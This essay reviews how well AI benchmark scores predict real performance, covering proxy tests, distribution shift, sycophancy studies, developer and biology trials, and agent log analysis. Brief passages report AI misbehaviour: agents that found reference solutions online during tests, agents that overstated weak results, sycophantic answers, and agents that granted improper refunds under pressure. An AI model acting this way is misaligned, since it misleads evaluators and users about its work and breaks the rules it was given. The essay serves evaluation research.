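These are good results for the price. At the costs Song and colleagues list, the 100 questions for SWT-Bench come to less than a dollar, and the full benchmark to about $421. Predicting equally well with a random subset of the agentic tasks cost roughly 100 times as much as with PACE. But the figures have no error bars.

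Testing on held-out models is essential because, with 44,000 questions and only 13 models, dozens of questions would correlate above 0.8 with the agentic scores by chance. Song and colleagues also tried lasso regression, a standard technique that selects questions and sets their weights in one step. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.99 with the scores of the models used to fit it, but only 0.46 for held-out models. PACE's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.81.

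SWE-bench Verified has the smallest average error in the table, 2.1 points, but also the worst ranking. The lasso results help explain why. On that benchmark, the lasso's held-out predictions had a rank correlation of just 0.15 but missed by only 2.8 points on average. Predictions that barely rank the models can come this close only if the models' scores are close together, so the 2.1-point error is less impressive than it looks.

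PACE can select questions that seem unrelated to the test they are meant to predict. SWE-bench Verified is a text-only programming test, but 63 of its 100 proxy questions come from VisualPuzzles and VisualWebBench, which test reasoning about images and understanding of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models well, whereas most of the models already handle the programming questions. So the proxy has some predictive validity without resembling the test it predicts, much like Cronbach and Meehl's test that predicts sweating. But there is little reason to expect the correlation to last if we can't interpret it.

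### Why APTBench found almost no relation

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more pessimistic result about general benchmarks. The aim was to tell early in a model's development whether it would make a good agent. Base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions, struggle with agentic tests. The study therefore compared base models' scores on five general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, with the finished versions' scores on agentic benchmarks. The data came from developers' published reports on 12 models, and some results were missing.

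Most of the correlations were weak and negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K but did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as two models that scored above 92 on GSM8K.

Both results are imprecise because they come from so few models, but the difference between 12 and 14 models is too small to explain the disagreement with PACE. If the true correlation were zero, samples of 12 models would usually give correlations between −0.57 and 0.57, so chance could explain the negative ones. Even many negative correlations aren't strong evidence when they all come from the same 12 models. A correlation of 0.81 from 14 models has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.5 to 0.94.

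A more important difference is that Song and colleagues gave both kinds of test to the same finished models. Qin and colleagues compared models before and after a stage of training that can greatly change agentic ability and that varies between developers. This probably weakened their correlations, but another of their results suggests it wasn't the only cause.

One benchmark contains nearly 6,000 questions built from successful attempts at agentic tasks. In a typical question, a base model sees the first few steps of an attempt and must choose the best next step or write the next command. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, though the comparison left out some models because their base versions aren't public. A cheap test can therefore predict agentic scores under these conditions if its questions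 are suitable.

The choice of questions also mattered in Song and colleagues' study, since PACE and the lasso used the same models and question pool but performed very differently on held-out models. The difference in method therefore probably explains most of the disagreement. Averages over general benchmarks include thousands of questions that nearly every current model gets right, while PACE is designed to select questions that still separate models. Computing plain benchmark averages for the 14 PACE models would test this more directly.

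### What a narrow range of models does to a correlation

The models that Qin and colleagues studied also had very similar general scores. Most were between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, while their SWE-bench Verified scores ranged from about 20 to over 60. A narrow range of scores on one test lowers its correlation with another even if the underlying relation is unchanged, which statisticians call range restriction.

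Suppose a proxy measures ability and correlates 0.90 with an agentic score across a wide range of models. The square of the correlation, 0.81, is the share of the variance in agentic scores that ability accounts for. The other 0.19 comes from everything else. Now keep only models of similar ability, so that the spread (standard deviation) of ability falls to a quarter. Its variance falls to a sixteenth, and the part it accounts for drops from 0.81 to 0.051. If the other causes vary as much as before, the new correlation is

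√(0.051 / (0.051 + 0.19)) ≈ 0.46

In general, if the spread shrinks to a fraction k of its former size, a correlation r becomes

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

The proxy's error in points is the same in both groups. If agentic scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in the wide group, that error is typically 8.7 points. But scores in the narrow group have a standard deviation of only 9.8 points, so guessing the group's average for every model would be nearly as accurate as using the proxy.

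Range restriction can turn a strong positive correlation into a weak one, but it can't make the true correlation negative. Chance alone is enough to explain the negative correlations in *APTBench*.

The narrow case is often the practical one, because a buyer usually has to choose between a few leading models. PACE's 84% accuracy on pairs is an average over easy and close pairs, and is probably lower for the close ones. Hardy and colleagues point out that even well-designed expensive tests become less reliable when the leading models are closely matched, because the variance between models (σ²_M) is then small. A proxy's published correlation is therefore hard to use without knowing how widely the models' scores varied.

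### New models and training towards the proxy

Holding out one model at a time is a fairly easy test of PACE. Eleven of the 14 models were closely related to another in the group, as Claude Opus 4.5 is to 4.6 and Kimi K2 is to K2.5, so the formula had usually been fitted to a similar model. Song and colleagues expect that errors may grow for a model with a substantially different architecture or training method, and they recommend refitting the proxy periodically.

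A new model can break the relation in several ways. It may have a skill that matters for agentic work but that none of the 19 cheap benchmarks measures. Developers may run it with a scaffold other than OpenHands, the one used for all the agentic results behind PACE. And once a model gets the best possible mark on all 100 questions, its successors can't get a higher predicted score, however much better they are at fixing bugs.

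Using a proxy to choose between models causes a milder problem. Suppose a developer compares many versions of a model and keeps one whose proxy score is two standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.90 and the relation is linear, that version's expected agentic score is 1.8 standard deviations above average. If the correlation among such similar versions is only 0.46, the expected score is still above average, but by 0.92 standard deviations, less than half the version's margin on the proxy.

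Training a model on the proxy test can break the relation between its proxy score and its score on the test the proxy stands in for. Strong models tend to do well on both visual puzzles and bug repair, perhaps because broad improvements in training help with both. But a developer who trains a model specifically on visual puzzles could raise its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified without making it any better at repairing bugs. Song and colleagues acknowledge this risk and expect it to grow as the chosen questions become widely known, but they did not measure how quickly the predictions would become less accurate.

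Suggested safeguards are to change the questions from time to time, keep them private until the evaluation, or draw a new set for each evaluation. A new random draw is easy when the proxy is a subset of a large benchmark, but it doesn't help if developers have trained on the whole benchmark. PACE needs questions that predict agentic scores, and identifying them requires results from models that have taken the agentic test. Someone therefore has to keep running the expensive test on at least some new models, to refit the formula and to notice when its errors start to grow.

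## Does a ranking survive when the inputs change?

Someone choosing between models may not need to know how well each will do in the target regime, only which will do better. A test could be valid for ranking models even if its scores are much too high for that regime, as long as the models that score higher also do better there. The first large-scale studies of whether rankings carry over to new inputs used image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to a category.

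### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks. In the main experiments, they trained models on images from one distribution, P, and measured each model's accuracy on new images from P and on images from a different distribution, Q. Depending on the experiment, Q was a careful reconstruction of the original benchmark, artificially fogged photographs, later satellite images, or pictures from wildlife cameras in new places.

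Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a plot of one accuracy against the other tends to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore put both on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal distribution has that percentage of its values. On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is 1.28 and 95% is 1.64. The models then lay close to a straight line:

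Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + b

If the slope a is 0.9 and the intercept b is −0.5, the formula gives 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.65 for a model with 90% accuracy on P, or about 74% accuracy on Q. For a model with 95% accuracy on P, it gives 0.9 × 1.64 − 0.5 = 0.98, or about 84% on Q. Both models do much worse on the new images, but they stay in the same order, and the better one's lead grows from 5 points to about 9.

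Any line with a positive slope preserves the order of models that lie exactly on it, but real models lie slightly off it, so how well the order holds depends on how closely the line fits. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed accuracy on Q that the line accounts for.

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a reconstruction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
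| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a reconstruction | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after earlier training on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, models stayed on the same line when their size, training time or amount of data from P changed. Earlier theory gave no reason to expect this, because its guarantees limit how far accuracy can change when P and Q are similar but otherwise allow almost any change.

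Even a close fit is less helpful for choosing between models with similar scores. Suppose models scatter around the example line with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale. Models scoring 90% and 95% on P would almost never swap ranks on Q, but models scoring 95% and 95.5% would swap about a quarter of the time. A narrow range of models causes the same difficulty for proxy tests.

### Why there is a line, and when it breaks

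Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of the line. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Inputs are normally distributed around μ in one class and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a direction θ of length 1 and assigns each input to a class by the sign of its dot product with θ. Its accuracy on P is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

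Now let the distribution shift. The centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the scatter becomes γσ. Substituting these into the expression for accuracy gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

The last term could push a classifier off the line. But in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. If β/γσ is 1 and d is 100,000, there is at least a 95% chance that the term is smaller than 0.009. With d at 10, the same 95% bound is 0.86, which is too loose to be useful. So with enough dimensions, the shift reduces every classifier's transformed accuracy by nearly the same factor, α/γ.

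The theory gives a slope but no intercept, so it can't explain a line with an intercept of −0.5. The proof covers only linear classifiers, although some non-linear ones followed the same trend in simulations. The theory is mainly useful for showing which assumptions produce the line.

One assumption is that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, models with equal accuracy on P can have very different accuracies on Q. Pretraining on other data can also break this assumption, usually to the model's benefit, because those data may contain information about the shift. This might explain why wildlife models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that were not.

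The other assumption is that the scatter keeps its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. As the theory predicted, R² was higher when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images (0.93) than when it was equally strong in every direction (0.44).

Accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one didn't follow a precise line on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models have to detect breast cancer. The test images came from a hospital that was not in the training data and used different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one, so a hospital choosing between them would have learned almost nothing from their equal scores. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

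The slope can even be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) finds that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on Q fall as accuracy on P rises. It also proves a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on Q, under certain conditions on the noise and the irrelevant features.

An evaluator without correct answers for the new inputs can still look for signs that a ranking may not hold. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that wherever neural networks' accuracies on the original and new inputs follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree do too. Measuring agreement requires only the models' answers. If agreement doesn't follow a line, accuracy probably doesn't either.

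### Do the benchmarks with a line test the right thing?

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model on its training data but doesn't hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes one from a set of lung X-rays. Many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and a model learned to use the tube as a cue.

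A change in inputs can reverse a ranking. Suppose 80% of the collapsed-lung images in a test show a tube. A model that relies only on tubes would detect 80% of the cases and outrank a model that relies on the lung itself and detects 70%. In an emergency department, where nobody has inserted a tube yet, the first model would detect none of the cases and the second would still detect 70%.

If spurious correlations were common and harmful, model rankings should often reverse when the inputs change. Yet on most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the original inputs also tend to be more accurate on the shifted ones, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the benchmarks are the problem. The paper derives the conditions under which a shift reveals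 that a model relies on a spurious feature, and shows that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark with the pattern therefore doesn't include the kind of shift that would expose such a model. Most of the leading datasets audited in the paper still show the pattern, so it recommends choosing datasets that don't.

This is a good argument against using such benchmarks as evidence that a model ignores shortcuts, but the line is still real. If the target regime differs from the test in much the same way that Q differed from P, the ranking may well hold. But the line doesn't show that the shortcuts in the test will also work in the target regime, so the evaluator needs some other reason to think they will.

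A strong overall correlation can also hide reversals within a single dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from another. The models' accuracies on the familiar and new images had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an optimiser to search for a large group of the new images with the lowest possible correlation. They found a group of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

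The remaining 23% of the images must therefore have produced the positive overall trend. Anyone who chose the model with the higher test score would tend to get the worse model for most of the X-rays.

An optimiser that searches for reversals will find some by luck, so the researchers kept separate models for the final check. This rules out a reversal peculiar to the models used in the search. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random groups of images and was near zero in the most frequently misclassified images, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The largest group they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about 6% of the images in a dataset of object sketches, but about half of the comments in a dataset for detecting toxic language.

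How a hospital should respond to this is less clear. Certain conditions of the lining around the lungs are more common in the 55,000 X-rays than in the full set, but the difference is modest (68% against 61% for one such label), so a hospital couldn't easily use it to tell which patients the ranking fails for. There may also be no real hospital that sees mainly patients from this group, where the ranking is reversed.

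### Equal scores from different rules

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called a related problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from P but behave differently elsewhere. Small accidents of training then determine which of these models a developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predicting illness from health records.

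In one study, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the model's final layer. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

The versions were then tested on a diagnostic set in which shared words are a misleading clue. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the two sentences contain the same words. On items that swapped subject and object like this, the versions scored from 0% to 66%. A version that scores 0% always treats the swapped sentence as following from the original. The standard training data contain few examples where this rule gives the wrong answer, so a model can adopt it and still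 do well on the standard test.

Ranking the 100 versions by their test scores would be pointless, because only 1.2 points separate the best from the worst. A retrained model that matches its predecessor's score may still behave differently under new operating conditions. To tell such versions apart, a developer needs a test on which their rules give different answers, or evidence from inside the network about which rule each one learned.

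This can be true even though so many models lie on a line, partly because the line compares models with very different accuracies. General ability then accounts for most of the variation on both tests. To remove that effect, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) predicts a language model's score on each shifted test from its score on familiar data, then correlates the prediction errors across the shifted tests. This is closer to what a buyer needs to know when comparing two models with the same benchmark score.

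### The same task in different words

The findings about the line and underspecification date from 2020 and 2021 and come from models trained for a single task. Current language models learn from such a wide range of text that it's hard to say which inputs are new to them. Evaluators can instead keep the task fixed and change how they present it.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) writes that researchers often revise their conclusions about which algorithm or architecture is best when they change the experimental settings. Nguyen also notes that models that can solve research-level mathematics problems have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

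Whether a change in wording changes a ranking depends on how much its effect differs between models, not on how large the average effect is. Suppose model A scores 10 for some fault with one wording and 34 with another, while model B scores 15 and 39. Both rise by 24 points, and A remains the better model. If A instead rises to 40 and B to 33, the average rise is still 24 points, but B is now better.

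The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured an effect of this average size in *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The study started with 40 yes/no questions with no clear answer, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. A language model rewrote each question as ten matching statements. Some were plain, others began with phrases such as "I believe that" or "the user is convinced that", and half of the ten denied the claim.

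GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each responded ten times to all 440 prompts. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every response from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a maximum of 15. Responses to questions scored close to zero, and those to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. If the percentage refers to the full scale, the difference is 3.6 points out of 15, which is large given the median score of 1.

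The underlying statistical estimate implies that the odds of a response scoring above any given cut-off were about 34 times as high for the other versions as for questions. For example, if 5% of responses to questions exceeded some score, about 64% of responses to the other versions would.

Part of this gap may come from the definition of sycophancy. A plain question doesn't reveal what the user thinks, so there is little for the model to agree with. But that can't explain why sycophancy also varied among prompts that did express a view. It was lowest for plain statements, higher for beliefs and slightly higher still for convictions. It was also higher when the user wrote "I" than when the prompt described "the user".

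The published intervals around these estimates are very narrow, but they are a poor guide to how the result would vary with new questions. The analysis covers only 40 questions, has no term for individual questions, and treats the two grades for each response as separate data points. Dubois and colleagues also caution that results may differ in longer conversations and with human-written prompts.

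GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models overall and GPT-5 the least, but the analysis doesn't show whether this ranking depends on wording. The statistical model adds a fixed amount for each wording and a fixed amount for each AI model, so a change of wording has the same effect on all three. Detecting a change in the ranking would require a further term for each combination of wording and AI model. Even then, a test made up only of questions would hardly separate the models, since all three scored near zero on questions.

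Comparing scores from different tests is riskier still. The estimated effect of wording was more than twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. If one evaluator had tested GPT-4o with questions and another had tested GPT-5 with statements of belief, GPT-5 would probably have looked more sycophantic. The choice of grader mattered nearly as much as which of those two models was tested. As a grader, Sonnet 4.5 gave consistently higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5.

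The way a test defines a perfect score can also distort a ranking. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which examines how tag questions like the one in its title affect 106 language models, points out that most measures of sycophancy record how far a model gives way, with zero as the best result. Such a measure can't record that a model has started to lean against the user's view, so a model that contradicts everyone could rank first.

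Changing who tells the story is a more demanding test than changing the grammar, because it shows whether a model's verdict depends on the facts. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested a model under several personas on 1,591 pairs of accounts of personal conflicts, with one account from each party. The model cleared both narrators of blame in 41% of pairs with a "soft" persona, 25% with the baseline persona and 19% with an "objective" one. All the personas had similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so ranking them by that score would have shown little difference between them.

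## Do test scores predict results in real work?

Most outcomes discussed so far have been test scores. To find out whether a score predicts results at work, researchers need an outcome measured separately, such as the hours a programmer spends on a job. Such studies are slow and expensive, so few exist, and newer models have often replaced the ones studied by the time the results appear.

If a model scores well but the work still goes badly, the cause may be something other than the model's age. The marking may have covered only part of what the job requires, the model may lack context that an experienced worker has, or people may use the model badly. Each cause needs a different remedy, but few studies can separate them.

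### Programmers who took longer with AI

In early 2025, leading models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help. There was also some evidence that AI made programmers faster. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, were 56% faster. But the task was small and standard, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

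Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial on real work for METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed jobs that needed doing on their own open-source projects, 246 in all. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. If they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured the percentage change in working time:

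S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

Jobs took an estimated 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but slightly harder jobs had landed in the AI group by chance, and the 19% corrects for that. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

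Because a coin flip decided which jobs allowed AI, the delay probably came from AI or from chance, but the coin flip doesn't show how AI might have caused it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible factors and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't use. This evidence comes from interviews, screen recordings and comparisons of subgroups. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any one factor, so it can't distinguish the effect of missing context from that of poor use of the tool.

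The result doesn't contradict the benchmark, because time saved and tasks solved are different quantities. Suppose a job takes T minutes by hand, and using AI costs c minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. With probability p, the AI's code is worth keeping after f minutes of repairs. Otherwise the developer discards it and does the job by hand. The expected time with AI is

c + p f + (1 − p) T

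which is less than T only if c < p(T − f). If the job takes an hour, the AI's code is worth keeping half the time and repairs take 20 minutes, then AI saves time only if prompting, waiting and checking take less than 20 minutes. The benchmark score is at best an estimate of p.

### Two ways of marking the same code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates p and f for work of this kind. METR gave 18 jobs from two of the trial's projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no developer involved. In 38% of attempts (give or take 19 points), the code passed every test the original developer had written for the job.

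METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts, four of which had passed those tests. None was ready to merge into the project. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. The reviewers estimated that the four would need 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time the original jobs took. They call these estimates very rough.

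Both marks were for the same code, so the gap between them must come from what each kind of marking covers. Human use of the tool can't explain it, because nobody was using the tool. But four passing attempts are far too few to estimate the size of the gap.

METR (2026) later made a larger comparison with maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, ranging from one released in mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark marks a patch by running two sets of tests, one to check that it fixes the problem and the other to check that existing features still work (Epoch AI).

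The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted in the past, without knowing which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, which suggests that decisions to accept a patch vary a lot. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human-written ones would score 100%.

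Even after this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points before it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the automatic tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's error bars don't reflect the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points.

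Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Models with similar automatic scores could differ in code quality. Claude Opus 4 had 60 patches that passed the tests, GPT-5 had 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

This comparison is a good way to isolate the effect of marking, but it doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the patch. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. It also found some evidence that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than automatic scores, but the evidence was much weaker when METR included only models that were the best available when they were released.

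### When developers won't work without AI

METR (2026) reported a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI changed the time per job by an estimated −18% (confidence interval −38% to +9%). For the new recruits, the estimated change was −4% (−15% to +9%).

The estimate for the ten returning developers went from a slowdown to a speedup. Better models could explain this, but developers had also changed how they used AI. More of them were using agents such as Claude Code, and some worked on other tasks while they waited. The trial can't separate these effects, and the confidence intervals from the two trials overlap slightly.

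The main difficulty was recruitment. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their jobs without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed had held back some jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose all jobs take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for 40% of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 20%. If developers leave half of the jobs that AI speeds up out of the sample, only a quarter of the sampled jobs benefit from AI, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%.

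METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of any speedup. In a progress report, METR (2026) still concludes that there are signs of a material speedup with more recent models. This is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect, since the main biases probably make AI look less helpful than it is. The slowdown from early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of newer tools.

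### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading language models have beaten experts on biology benchmarks that cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and general knowledge, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no relevant experience.

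The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had chosen these models for their scores on three benchmarks relevant to the work: ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and cloning scenarios. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to complete a series of tasks without guidance from staff. The main outcome was completing three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

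| | Internet alone | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: rate assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks: rate forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks: observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture alone: observed | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the group with models completed the core tasks, which is too few to show that the models made no difference. The group with models completed them at 0.79 times the rate of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 implied by the experts' forecast. Both groups succeeded much less often than the forecasters expected, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

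Other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without. The group with models also completed cell culture about six days sooner. A later analysis, not planned in advance, pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models may have no effect.

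Several things may explain why good benchmark scores led to so little practical benefit. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The benchmarks also don't test manual skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it.

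Chat records show that the models also made mistakes, often giving incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, even though cloning scenarios were among the benchmarks used to select them. Poor use by novices therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the trial randomised only access to the models, so it can't measure how much each cause contributed. Giving trained biologists the same choice of tools would be one way to separate these causes. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the results as a worst case for newer models, or for people with more practice using them.

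### Six days on an unpublished research question

AI agents have beaten human experts at some narrow research tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. In these tasks, the agent tries to improve a number that a program can check. Open-ended research also requires someone to choose what to measure and to recognise when an approach has failed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with web access, $3,000 for calls to AI models and a further budget for computing. The researchers who had submitted the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference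 submissions. They had spent months on the same questions, so they were better placed than ordinary reviewers to judge the work.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested their ideas on small synthetic or hand-built datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither spent half of its budget for AI calls.

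The agents worked alone, so human use of the tool can't explain this outcome. Lack of feedback doesn't explain it well either, because the agents had sent drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings without changing the research.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. This makes it less likely that a particular model or its agent software caused the failures, though better instructions might still have improved both runs. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5.

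### When a test score is too low

Evaluators call it under-elicitation when a test fails to bring out what a system can do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from several evaluators. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 16%. On a benchmark where agents reproduce published research, the marking allowed too little variation in numerical answers, so Claude Opus 4.5's measured accuracy was 17% too low. Changes to the scaffold raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by up to 20%.

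Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities by limiting how many tokens (pieces of text) it can process. In one set of cyberattack tests, performance kept rising as this limit increased, up to 50 million tokens. A test that stops much earlier will underestimate what an attacker could do by letting the model continue. Models may also refuse to carry out attacks that they could perform, and evaluators often count these refusals as failures.

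Kirgis and colleagues studied in detail τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent has to handle requests from a simulated customer, use a booking database and follow the airline's policy. They used results from 13 models and measured the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, averaged over tasks.

They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In some, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Others had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database or the marking. When they excluded these tasks, the models' average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been below 2%.

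Some of this increase may come from how they found the faults. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing those tasks would raise the average even if some were difficult rather than faulty. But they checked each one by hand, and a team at Amazon had independently flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks, along with four others.

A test can also overestimate agents on some tasks and underestimate them on others. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. It also describes an experiment that compared simulated customers with real ones on τ-Bench's retail tasks. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents on the hardest tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction to the average score could fix both errors.

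### What transcripts can show

Log analysis means studying the full record of a test, including the instructions, the agent's reasoning and actions, any error messages, and how the marker reached its decision. It can reveal why an agent passed or failed. For example, when METR checked its comparison of automatic and human marking, it discovered that some agents had found the original developer's solution online. METR excluded those attempts, which would otherwise have counted as evidence that the agents could do the work.

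Transcripts can also show whether a success is likely to carry over to real customers. Kirgis and colleagues selected 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules. An AI judge read the transcripts and recorded each case where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two had similar benchmark scores. A company whose customers often argue for exceptions would have reason to prefer Gemini, though 13 tasks are too few to estimate the size of its advantage.

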